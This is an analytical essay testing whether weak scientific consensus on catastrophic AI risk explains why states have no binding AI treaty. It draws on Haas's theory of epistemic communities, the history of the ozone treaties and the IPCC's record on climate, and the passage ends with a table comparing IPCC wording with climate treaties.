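# Does weak scientific consensus on catastrophic AI risk explain the absence of binding international limits?

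## What is the claim, and what is an epistemic community?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Governments have discussed these dangers openly since 2023. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration stating that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, listed "threats to humanity as a whole" among the risks her government meant to address (quoted in Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

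As of late 2026, however, states have adopted no treaty to prevent such a catastrophe. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, judges that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on global AI governance.

A binding limit is a restriction that a state accepts as an obligation under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty. If the state breaks it, the other parties can demand that it stop and can use whatever remedies the treaty provides. A declaration or voluntary pledge creates no such obligation, and a government that abandons one risks little more than embarrassment. Climate diplomacy has produced both kinds of commitment. The Kyoto Protocol, as Bommasani notes, set legally binding emission targets for developed countries.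 The Paris Agreement is also a treaty, but it set a common temperature goal and let each state decide how much to cut.

A limit can be binding without being enforced. In Chatham House's view, most international institutions lack the means to constrain powerful states and companies on AI, so a treaty might well be weak in practice. But states have not agreed to any binding limits, even ones that would be weakly enforced.

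### The claim in four links

One explanation of this gap points to the experts. AI researchers disagree in public about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might come, and governments therefore lack the common understanding that earlier treaties are said to have rested on. Set out in full, the explanation is a causal chain:

1. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk.
2. Because experts disagree, governments have no shared risk picture, meaning an understanding of the danger, its causes and its consequences that they hold in common.
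3. Because governments have no shared risk picture, they do not accept binding limits.
4. If they had one, they would accept binding limits.

Each link in the claim could be false even if the others are true. Experts might agree more than their public disputes suggest, or disagree only on points that don't affect policy. Governments might form a shared view of the risk from accidents or their own intelligence services before researchers agree, or stay divided long after researchers do. States might accept limits without a shared view, for instance because each fears what a rival will do with the technology. They might also agree about the danger and still refuse limits, because they would have to give up too much or because none trusts the others to comply.

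Even if the lack of a shared picture of the risk blocks a treaty, supplying that picture may not produce a treaty, because other obstacles could remain. If rivalry between states would have blocked a treaty anyway, expert disagreement could be a real obstacle and still explain very little about why no treaty exists.

Bommasani defends only part of this chain. He finds that AI policy has no established process for forming a scientific consensus and argues that having one would lead to better policy. He also grants that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, treats building scientific consensus as one of five processes connected with an agreement, alongside standards, audits, verification and incentives. Both positions could be right even if something other than weak consensus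 explains the absence of binding limits.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that many decision-makers now know that AI might pose catastrophic risks, but he questions how vividly they imagine what that would mean and how willing they are to take unusual steps. He also thinks that uncertainty is itself a reason for precaution. His view of decision-makers is one advocate's impression, not the result of a survey. If he is right, though, many governments already have the information that more agreement among experts would give them.

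### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

The theory behind the claim comes from the study of international relations. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) asked how officials work out their state's interests when they do not understand the technical side of a problem. Many theories of international politics leave out that question because they treat those interests as already clear.

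Haas answered that officials turn to epistemic communities. An epistemic community is "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose claim to knowledge useful for policy carries authority. Its members share four things. An example would be a network of nineteenth-century physicians and engineers who work on cholera.

1. They share values, which give them a reason to act. The cholera specialists think that governments owe people water that will not kill them.
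2. They share causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would change it. They hold that a microbe in sewage-tainted water causes the disease, so filtering the water should reduce it.
3. They share tests of validity, that is, standards for what counts as evidence. They accept a comparison of two districts with different water supplies, and they dismiss a report that the street where people fell ill smelled bad.
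4. They share a policy enterprise, a practical project to which they apply their knowledge. They advise cities on waterworks and ports on inspecting ships.

The four parts together distinguish an epistemic community from similar groups. An interest group has values and a project, but it will not give up its position when evidence contradicts it, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs. A profession has common knowledge without common values. On Haas's account, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesian economists might form an epistemic community. In whaling politics, whale scientists were the epistemic community, and the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not.

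Haas's epistemic communities have relatively few members, whereas Bommasani defines a scientific consensus as "a general agreement among experts in a scientific field" that rests on evidence accumulated over time. One organised network could persuade several governments even while its field is badly split, so open disagreement among AI researchers does not show that AI lacks an epistemic community. Haas studies the network's political influence and does not require its advice to be correct.

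The causal sequence begins with uncertainty. Officials can only partly estimate a problem's consequences, and the success of their policy depends on what other states choose. They often do not notice how little they understand until a shock, such as a crisis or a scientific finding that reaches the news, upsets their routine. They then look for advice. According to Haas, they need a description of how a process works, how it interacts with other processes and what would probably follow from each course of action. He expressly excludes guesses about the probability of single events.

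The next stage is interpretation, in which the specialists explain the data rather than passing it on raw, and their explanation reflects their own causal beliefs and values. In Haas's last stage, institutionalisation, members of the network take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, officials delegate work to them, and their way of seeing the problem becomes the usual one. Cooperation can then continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted.

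Experts can change what a state believes its interests to be. Sometimes they tell officials directly, and sometimes they point out features of the problem from which officials draw their own conclusions, such as who would gain and who would lose from a ban on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A trading state might regard ship inspections as a nuisance until its officials accept that ships carry cholera, after which it may want inspections in its own ports and its neighbours'. Its government then tries to persuade other governments. If enough of them agree, their policies converge without coercion.

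This is the most attractive part of the theory for anyone who wants a treaty on AI, because it suggests that rival states that now see a limit as a sacrifice could come to see it as protection. But Haas concedes that the influence of experts remains "conditioned and bounded by international and national structural realities", chiefly power. He drew this partly from John Ikenberry's study, in the same special issue, of the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War. Ikenberry found that agreement among economists shaped policy only in areas at some distance from political conflict. AI is not such an area at present. Even the international AI summits are, in Bommasani's words, "inextricably entangled with high-level (geo)politics".

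Haas also acknowledged that officials use experts for their own purposes. They may ask for advice to justify a decision they have already made, and blame the advisers if it goes badly. They may also use data about a danger to defend a policy of "wait and watch" until someone else is responsible. When a minister says that scientists have not made up their minds, an observer cannot tell from the statement alone whether this uncertainty is the real reason for inaction or an excuse.

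Haas comes closest to supporting the four-link claim when he writes that states must reach some consensus on the nature and scope of a problem before they can agree on whether and how to deal with it together. That is a consensus among states, and it supports the third link. He is more guarded about divided experts, observing that governments tend to settle an issue on political instead of technical grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Political grounds can favour a treaty as well as prevent one.

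Haas gives even less support for the fourth link. States have reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, as in the studies he cites of how Britain, Canada and the United States regulated particular pesticides. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, experts agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gain, and the talks collapsed. So a consensus helps a treaty only if what the experts agree on gives states a reason to want one.

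Haas thought researchers could test claims of this kind, but that it would take a good deal of work. They would have to identify the network's members, establish what those members believe, trace their contacts with officials, and ask what governments would have done without them. It helps to compare countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, and the years before it appeared with the years after. Few researchers have done this. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's article, and reported that scholars rarely apply his four-part definition and mostly use the term loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy. Dunlop also warned against measuring success by international coordination, because Haas's well-known cases show the most that experts can achieve, not what they usually achieve. An expert network on AI could teach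 governments a great deal without producing a treaty.

### Revisions to the theory

By 2013, critics had raised several objections to the theory of epistemic communities. Ronald Krebs argued that leaders may rely on experts for technical questions, such as the effects of pollution, but seldom for the basic questions of foreign policy. James Sebenius argued that experts get their way by bargaining and building coalitions, as other political actors do. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) defended the theory and revised it in four ways.

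Cross mainly changed the concept by treating the strength of an epistemic community as a matter of degree. She expects a cohesive network to persuade better than a loose one, and she traces cohesion to professionalism: demanding selection and training, frequent meetings, common professional norms and a common culture. Such a network can initially disagree on the substance and still reach a joint position. Cross offers this as a hypothesis for comparative research.

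Cross also rethought the role of uncertainty. Haas had looked for the influence of experts mainly after crises, but Cross sees uncertainty as a nearly constant feature of international politics and argues that more of it does not necessarily bring experts more influence. Governments can also perceive an issue as uncertain when the science is firm, as some have with climate change. Her example of experts settling a disputed question is the history of cholera. Until the 1890s, scientists could not agree whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. Once they did agree, she writes, states were able to adopt international sanitary rules for the first time. This example fits the four-link claim, but Cross covers it in a few lines and does not try to separate the effect of scientific agreement from that of other changes in those years.

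Two further revisions broadened who counts as a member of an epistemic community. Members may work inside government, and a government may even have brought them together. Their expertise need not be scientific, so Cross includes certain groups of generals, diplomats and clergy. Haas had never restricted the term to natural scientists, although most later research did. Cross points to Emanuel Adler's study of American arms-control experts during the Cold War. They could not test their theories about nuclear war, but policymakers treated the theories as proven. An AI catastrophe is similarly hypothetical, and on Cross's version of the theory, the lack of a test case would not in itself stop experts from persuading governments.

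Cross suggests that when several epistemic communities present conflicting evidence, each faces a higher barrier to influencing policy. Dunlop describes such a case in her research on growth hormones in farming. Expert networks in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and policymakers on each side used their own experts to justify their policy. This counts in favour of the second link, since the experts and the governments were divided in the same case. But the causation may also run the other way. Dunlop notes that governments sometimes select experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and where they do, the disagreement among experts partly results from the disagreement among governments.

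AI has at least one candidate for an epistemic community, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens them to the Pugwash Conference, the Cold War meetings of scientists that it credits with influencing several arms-control treaties. The participants would meet Haas's definition only if they share causal beliefs and tests of validity, as well as a worry about AI.

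### What experts can agree or disagree about

A statement that experts agree or disagree is incomplete until it names the proposition. On catastrophic AI risk there are at least five.

1. That a hazard exists. For a study of which AI risks are most urgent, researchers consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The title of this press release suggests broad agreement that there is something to fear, though people who agree to rank dangers have mostly accepted beforehand that some exist.
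2. How it works. Warnings of human extinction from AI mostly remain vague, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) complains, and there is a lack of accounts that trace, step by step, how present systems could come to pose a catastrophic threat.
3. How probable it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent, while the equally prominent Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng hold the opposite view. The contrast comes from If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of a book that campaigns on the danger, which takes the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature field.
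4. When it would come. Two researchers who give the same odds may expect the danger in three years or in forty, and a government has less reason to bind itself now if it believes the second.
5. What would prevent it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which developers would face special requirements. Someone who expects dangerous systems to need little computing power could accept everything else on this list and still reject that treaty.

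Agreement on one of these carries over only partly to the next. For example, Bengio's case for precaution requires agreement that the hazard is real and serious, but not on its probability. A treaty text has to name something that states will limit, so its drafters must address what would prevent the harm.

The five also carry unequal weight in the theory of epistemic communities. Hinton and LeCun disagree about probability. Haas included how a process works and what each course of action would lead to in the information that officials seek from experts, but not the probability of single events. By that standard, vagueness about mechanism is a worse obstacle to a shared picture of the risk than the gap between two estimates. To write sanitary rules against cholera, for example, governments needed to know whether water or bad air spread the disease, and an agreed figure for the odds of an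 epidemic would have added little. But cholera was already killing people, so nobody had to be persuaded that an epidemic could happen. No AI catastrophe has happened, so a government deciding whether to accept costly limits has more reason to ask how likely one is.

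## How far did scientists agree when states signed the ozone treaties?

Scientists predicted the loss of the ozone layer years before anyone measured it, so governments had to decide about ozone, as they must about AI, while the danger was still a forecast. In 1987 they accepted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol, which has become the standard example of politicians acting on expert advice. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025) write in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* that policymakers "listened to science". But some of the most important findings came after states signed, so the case does not clearly support the view that binding limits depend on expert agreement.

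### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is, and radiation there splits them and releases chlorine. According to the encyclopedia article *A Hole in the Sky*, a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of each reaction free to start another. Halons, related compounds containing bromine, do similar damage.

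Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and harms crops. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that losing 5 per cent of the ozone lets about 10 per cent more of this radiation reach the ground.

### From the first warning to the Vienna Convention, 1974–1985

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) deplete the ozone layer in *Nature* in 1974. Few scientists publicly supported them at first, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the findings, and a trade magazine suggested that the two men were Soviet agents.

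The United States acted before the dispute ended. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. In 1978 regulators banned non-essential CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products, mainly spray cans. Canada and Sweden also enacted bans, but most of Europe did not.

Meanwhile the US National Academy of Sciences kept changing its estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose. Its figure in 1976 was 7.5 per cent. In 1979 an Academy panel raised it to 16.5 per cent and expected half of that loss within thirty years, as Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion*. A British government report described such estimates as of doubtful significance. The Academy then lowered its own to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per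 cent in February 1984, less than a quarter of the 1979 figure. The difference mattered because the Academy calculated in 1982 that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer.

The figures changed partly because the chemistry was hard to model. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light take place in the stratosphere, according to a note in Haas's study of the ozone case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). Most models left some of them out. The figures also depended on how much CFC the industry would sell, which nobody knew, so even a perfect model of the chemistry would not have produced a single agreed forecast. If emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

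When diplomats met in Vienna in March 1985, the Academy's latest estimate was its lowest so far. The diplomats agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The parties promised to cooperate in research, exchange information and adopt policies on activities that might damage the ozone layer. The convention sets no limit on CFCs and mentions them only in an annex, in a list of substances "thought to have the potential" to alter the layer.

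This sequence fits the view that weak evidence produces weak treaties. But the European Community, whose companies wanted to keep their share of the CFC market, also opposed controls. The outcome at Vienna does not show whether the weak evidence or this opposition mattered more.

### From the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol, 1985–1987

Two months after states signed the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. They blamed CFCs but, as Andersen and colleagues point out, had no proof.

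The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed people, but at first it did not bring scientists closer to agreement. No model had predicted it. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without any visible effect on ozone before the ozone collapsed. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee that during the negotiations most scientists had regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

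Scientists came closer together through a joint review of the evidence. In the early 1980s, six bodies, including NASA, the European Community and the British government, had each commissioned their own report on ozone. In an interview for *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002), Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, recalled that industry and others looked for the differences between these reports instead of what they had in common. He said he therefore worked towards a single international assessment.

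About 150 scientists of various nationalities spent more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, with support from NASA, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the European Commission and others. The report came out in 1986 and ran to nearly 1,100 pages.

Negotiators had a single assessment, but no one had yet detected the predicted damage. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decrease. The assessment gave negotiators one account of the evidence and its gaps, so governments could no longer choose whichever of six reports suited them.

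Formal talks on a protocol began in December 1986. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired them, thought states could cut CFCs by no more than 10 to 20 per cent over the next decade. On 16 September, 24 countries and the European Commission signed a protocol that required a 50 per cent cut over about ten years. It covered five CFCs and three halons.

No decisive evidence had emerged in those seven months. In 1987 UNEP convened scientists to compare their models' predictions under different controls, which may have helped negotiators choose among those controls. But the size of the cut was a compromise. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, similarly describes the list of controlled chemicals as a balance between precaution and commercial interests.

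### Proof and phase-out, 1987–1990

While the negotiators were in Montreal, scientists were flying two research aircraft over Antarctica to study the ozone loss. About two weeks after the signing, they announced their first results, which showed that the stratosphere contained a great deal of chlorine and that that spring's ozone loss was the worst on record. In October the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible.

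In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reviewed all the earlier measurements as well as the new ones, reported that ozone had also declined outside Antarctica. Between 1969 and 1986 it had fallen by small but significant amounts over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Models had predicted that this loss was at least twenty years away.

Parson's (2003) chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, from his history of the ozone regime, dates the turning point the same way. In 1985 scientists made two disturbing claims, of extreme seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica and of large losses worldwide. They resolved these claims only in the year after the protocol, and calls to eliminate CFCs then spread.

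Scientists also concluded from the new findings that the Antarctic ozone hole would be permanent if chlorine and bromine stayed at their existing levels. For the ozone to recover, chlorine had to fall from about three parts per billion to two. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000. They also added to the list of controlled chemicals and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

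### Haas's explanation and its critics

Haas interviewed more than 35 people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and used documents from UNEP and the US State Department. He concluded that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected when and how strictly governments regulated CFCs.

According to Haas, members of the network gathered information and passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, persuaded individual officials, helped draft policy, and took control of some decision-making channels. He considers their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest CFC producer, the most important because it changed the conditions under which other governments and firms had to decide.

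A chart of the network Haas describes, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Rowland, Molina, McElroy and Watson alongside two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Benedick. Benedick's statement that science was the indispensable element in the treaty's success is therefore not independent evidence for Haas's account.

Benedick says that the danger rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts", and also that international scientific consensus was essential. These statements are compatible if the consensus was about the state of the evidence. He describes it as an accepted body of data and analysis, without which governments that began so far apart could not have reached a settlement. Scientists can agree on what they have measured and how far to trust a model while still disagreeing about how much ozone the world will lose.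 They shared the tests of validity and main causal beliefs in Haas's definition, but not a firm forecast.

Other participants give a similar account. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) write in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* that the scientific proof was not conclusive at the time and that the treaty embodied the precautionary principle. Stephen Andersen later helped run the protocol's technology panel. Like Benedick, he has some reason to make the decision look bold, but the dates of the Antarctic flights and the Trends Panel support what he says.

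Grundmann doubts that scientific consensus drove the treaty at all, although the WMO says its assessments provided the basis for the negotiations at both Vienna and Montreal. He accepts that governments used the assessments to justify controls, but he thinks that public alarm, which outspoken scientists helped to create, mattered much more. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many of Rowland's colleagues considered him an extremist for demanding a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Grundmann argues that, strictly speaking, no epistemic community existed before the joint assessments.

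He has good evidence that reluctant governments were pressured. The American delegation courted journalists to raise expectations that those governments would have to meet. American campaigners in Britain gave so many television interviews and prompted so many parliamentary questions that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

His evidence from the press is weaker. He counts two reports in the German press in the weeks before the protocol, against eight in the *New York Times* alone. But according to Falkner, German aerosol makers had agreed to reduce their use of CFCs before Montreal, so heavy coverage just before the signing cannot have been necessary in every country. Grundmann and Haas also disagree less than they seem to. Rowland is an advocate in one account and a member of the network in the other, and these roles are compatible because a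 scientist can frighten the public and advise officials in the same year.

Karen Litfin raises a different objection in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that students of international relations need a broader idea of power that includes the use of knowledge. Scientific findings do not determine policy by themselves, and people with rival aims can use the same findings, so it matters who interprets them for officials and how.

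Scientific assessments could narrow what each side was able to claim about the atmosphere, but they could not settle how much risk a government should accept. Given the same incomplete evidence, the governments of Canada, Norway, Sweden and several other countries decided that delay was the greater risk, while European governments with large chemical industries preferred to wait. In 1987 DuPont's representatives told Congress that the science was not yet conclusive and denied that a crisis was imminent, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Inside the Reagan administration, opponents of controls claimed that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

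Haas recommended comparing countries, and for ozone the comparison suggests that scientists' access to officials influenced governments more than a discovery made at home. The network of scientists was strong in the United States, which pressed for controls. Britain resisted them, although British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. In 1985 the British government stopped funding their Antarctic mission, for reasons Benedick considers obviously political. The American chemical manufacturers' association replaced the funding because it wanted to know what the research would show.

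But scientists were not the only difference between the two countries. American aerosol companies had given up CFCs by the end of the 1970s, so the United States had less to lose from controls. Procedure also mattered, because a rotating committee of three members first formulated the European Community's position. Haas notes that the Community could support stricter controls once Britain was no longer on the committee.

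### Industry and substitutes

Falkner gives companies a larger role, especially in the years after 1987. DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. It could afford to because it had spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s, and CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987. Many observers suspected that it wanted a treaty to create a market for the substitutes.

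This helps to explain why the treaty met less resistance in the United States than in Europe, but not why its terms were so strict. DuPont had asked for a cap on growth, whereas the protocol required producers to halve their output.

In March 1988, shortly after the Trends Panel reported, DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out of CFCs. Haas and Falkner interpret this decision differently. DuPont's managers credited the science, and Falkner concedes that this supports Haas, but he denies that the report compelled the decision. He considers its evidence inconclusive, whereas Benedick says it implicated CFCs beyond dispute. Most companies that used CFCs continued to defend the 50 per cent cut, and Hoechst, the largest German producer, did not endorse a phase-out until December.

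The timing suggests that the panel's findings prompted DuPont to act. The company had no complete set of replacements ready, and in 1988 the industry did not expect to produce the main new refrigerant on a commercial scale before 1993. But other companies had the same report, and their responses depended on their business.

Substitutes mattered most between Montreal and London. In 1987 neither the producers nor the users of CFCs accepted that a full phase-out was feasible. The electronics industry had insisted that it could not clean circuit boards without CFCs. In 1988 AT&T and a small company, Petroferm, announced a cleaning agent that Benedick says came from citrus fruit, and within a few years the large electronics firms had committed to giving up CFCs. World consumption of the CFC these firms used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

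The dates that governments proposed in London reflected how ready their companies were. The European Community wanted to phase out CFCs by 1997, and Hoechst was prepared for an early date. The United States and Japan preferred 2000, and DuPont doubted that it could manage 1997. These governments all had the same scientific reports. Litfin, quoted by Falkner, attributes the later revisions to observed ozone losses and rapid progress in alternative technologies.

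In 1988 UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, organised four expert panels for the Montreal Protocol, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Parson calls these panels the centrepieces of the regime's structure for adapting to new knowledge. The technology panel included engineers from companies that were already replacing CFCs, so governments no longer had to rely only on lobbyists to tell them what was possible. In 1989 the panel reported that the world could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by over 95 per cent by 2000. Experts thus settled the question of feasibility after states had accepted binding limits, and they could do so partly because the limits had given companies a reason to look for substitutes.

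### What scientists had settled by September 1987

When states signed the protocol, scientists agreed much more on some of the five questions than on others. On probability, they argued mainly about how much ozone would disappear.

| Object of agreement | In September 1987 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| That a hazard exists | Broad agreement that CFCs could thin the ozone layer, but no accepted proof that they had | The Trends Panel reported loss over the northern hemisphere in March 1988 |
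| How it works | Broad agreement on the chlorine reaction, but none on the cause of the Antarctic hole | The flights and the Trends Panel tied the hole to CFCs and halons |
| How probable or how large it is | Unsettled, after Academy estimates from 2 to 16.5 per cent | The models proved to have underestimated the loss |
| When it would come | Models put global loss at least twenty years away | Measurements showed that it had already begun |
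| What would prevent it | Agreement that lower emissions would help, but not on how deep a cut was needed or feasible | Scientists called for a phase-out in 1988–89, and engineers judged it largely feasible |

When states signed the ozone treaties, scientists broadly agreed on the basic mechanism of ozone loss and the direction of the remedy, but not on the size of the danger, and their models were wrong about its timing. This fits Haas's view that officials care more about the mechanism than the odds. It also weakens any argument that states cannot accept binding limits until experts agree on how bad a danger is and when it will arrive.

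Better evidence still made a difference. States accepted a 50 per cent cut on the basis of a theory, and agreed to a phase-out after scientists had measured the damage. Substitutes also improved in those three years, so the evidence does not fully explain the stricter limits, but the panel's findings and DuPont's response to them both depended on the research.

It is harder to say whether governments shared a view of the risk in 1987. They had a common assessment, and Benedick thinks they could not have agreed without it. But according to the International Science Council's summary of their book, Charles Sabel and David Victor argue that the protocol began from a "thin" consensus, with limited agreement among the negotiators on the risks. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem". Some countries had reasons to join that did not depend on the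 science, including the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members and, from 1990, its fund for developing countries. The governments that signed in Montreal agreed enough to act on one class of chemicals, made by a few large producers, but they did not all have the same view of the danger.

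## Did growing agreement in the IPCC bring binding climate limits?

Governments limited CFCs before scientists had measured the damage. With climate change, they have had more than thirty years of IPCC reports in which scientists became steadily surer that people were warming the planet, but the treaties did not become more binding. States agreed to binding national targets in 1997, when scientists were still tentative about whether they could detect human influence, and moved to targets of their own choosing in 2015, when scientists were almost certain. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a shared view of a danger led states to accept binding limits.

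### How the IPCC works

The main record of this growing confidence is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies, the WMO and UNEP, founded in 1988. Scientific conferences had already issued strong statements on the climate, but many people thought politicians needed more than statements before they would act, according to Pearce and Mahony (2023). An advisory group set up in 1986 had little money and was arguably too far from policymaking to be effective. The IPCC now has 195 member governments. It appoints scientists to review published research and does none of its own.

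Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* describes the IPCC's procedure for people planning a similar body on drug-resistant infections. A major IPCC assessment takes five to eight years.

1. Governments decide to produce a report, elect a bureau of experts to lead it, and approve an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects them. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees. The panel does not pay them.
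3. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Under the rules that the IPCC (2024) describes, authors must answer each of these comments in writing.
4. Governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers, a short document containing the main findings.
5. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They accept the much longer report behind it without going through every sentence.

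Authors also have to state how sure they are of their findings. As the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains, their confidence depends on the evidence available and on how far the scientific literature agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a scale of words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance above 66 per cent, "very likely" above 90 and "extremely likely" above 95. An official can therefore tell a firm finding from a tentative one and compare one report with the next. But Haas (2018), in *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics*, objects that authors never firmly settled how to judge their own confidence, and that different chapters of the fifth assessment applied the scale inconsistently.

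### What government approval buys and costs

Approving IPCC reports gives governments a stake in the findings. Hughes, in *Governments*, quotes the IPCC's first chairman, Bert Bolin, who said that many countries "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". Officials who review drafts also learn the subject, and a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dispute it in a negotiation. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* that delegates at the UN climate talks do not usually question the panel's official view. The IPCC produces something close to a shared picture of the risk, at least on paper.

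Governments do not take part in the IPCC equally. Only about half of the members regularly send delegates, and about a quarter are active. Hughes found that ten countries made 64 per cent of the interventions from the floor at a 2010 session in South Korea. Many poorer governments lack the staff to review long technical drafts, so their agreement may mean only that they did not object.

Because governments must approve the text, they can weaken it. The panel decides by consensus and has to accommodate any objection that a member presses hard. In 2023, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. In 1995, observers saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, working with Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates in what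 looked like an attempt to delay the session. The panel later restricted such groups' right to intervene.

Governments also argue over who leads the panel and when it reports. Robert Watson, who had organised the joint ozone assessment, later chaired the IPCC and lost his bid for a second term in 2002. The Bush administration opposed him because he had called for action on the climate, although some members just thought it was time for a chairman from a developing country. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that in late 2025 governments still could not agree on a timetable for the next assessment. Many wanted the main reports finished in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts.

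Agreement may also depend on who takes part. *Whose Views?*, a commentary from the Ottawa policy centre CIPS, argues that a consensus report would be impossible if the panel included more disciplines, more scholars from the global South and traditional knowledge. That probably goes too far for the physics of warming, because researchers everywhere use the same measurements, but it is more plausible for advice on what governments should do.

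### Scientific confidence and the treaties

The table compares the IPCC's wording on human causation with what states agreed next.

| IPCC report | Wording on human causation | What states agreed next | National emission targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming could still be natural, and unequivocal detection is unlikely for a decade or more | Framework Convention, 1992 | Not binding: developed countries would aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000 |
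| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding on developed countries: about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | No new treaty, but Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States | No new targets |
| 2007 | The same finding, now very likely | Copenhagen Accord, 2009, and an extension of Kyoto, 2012 | Voluntary under the accord, binding on a smaller group under the extension |
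| 2013 | People are extremely likely to be the main cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each state chooses its own and has no legal duty to reach it |
| 2021 | Human influence is "unequivocal" | No new treaty | As under Paris |

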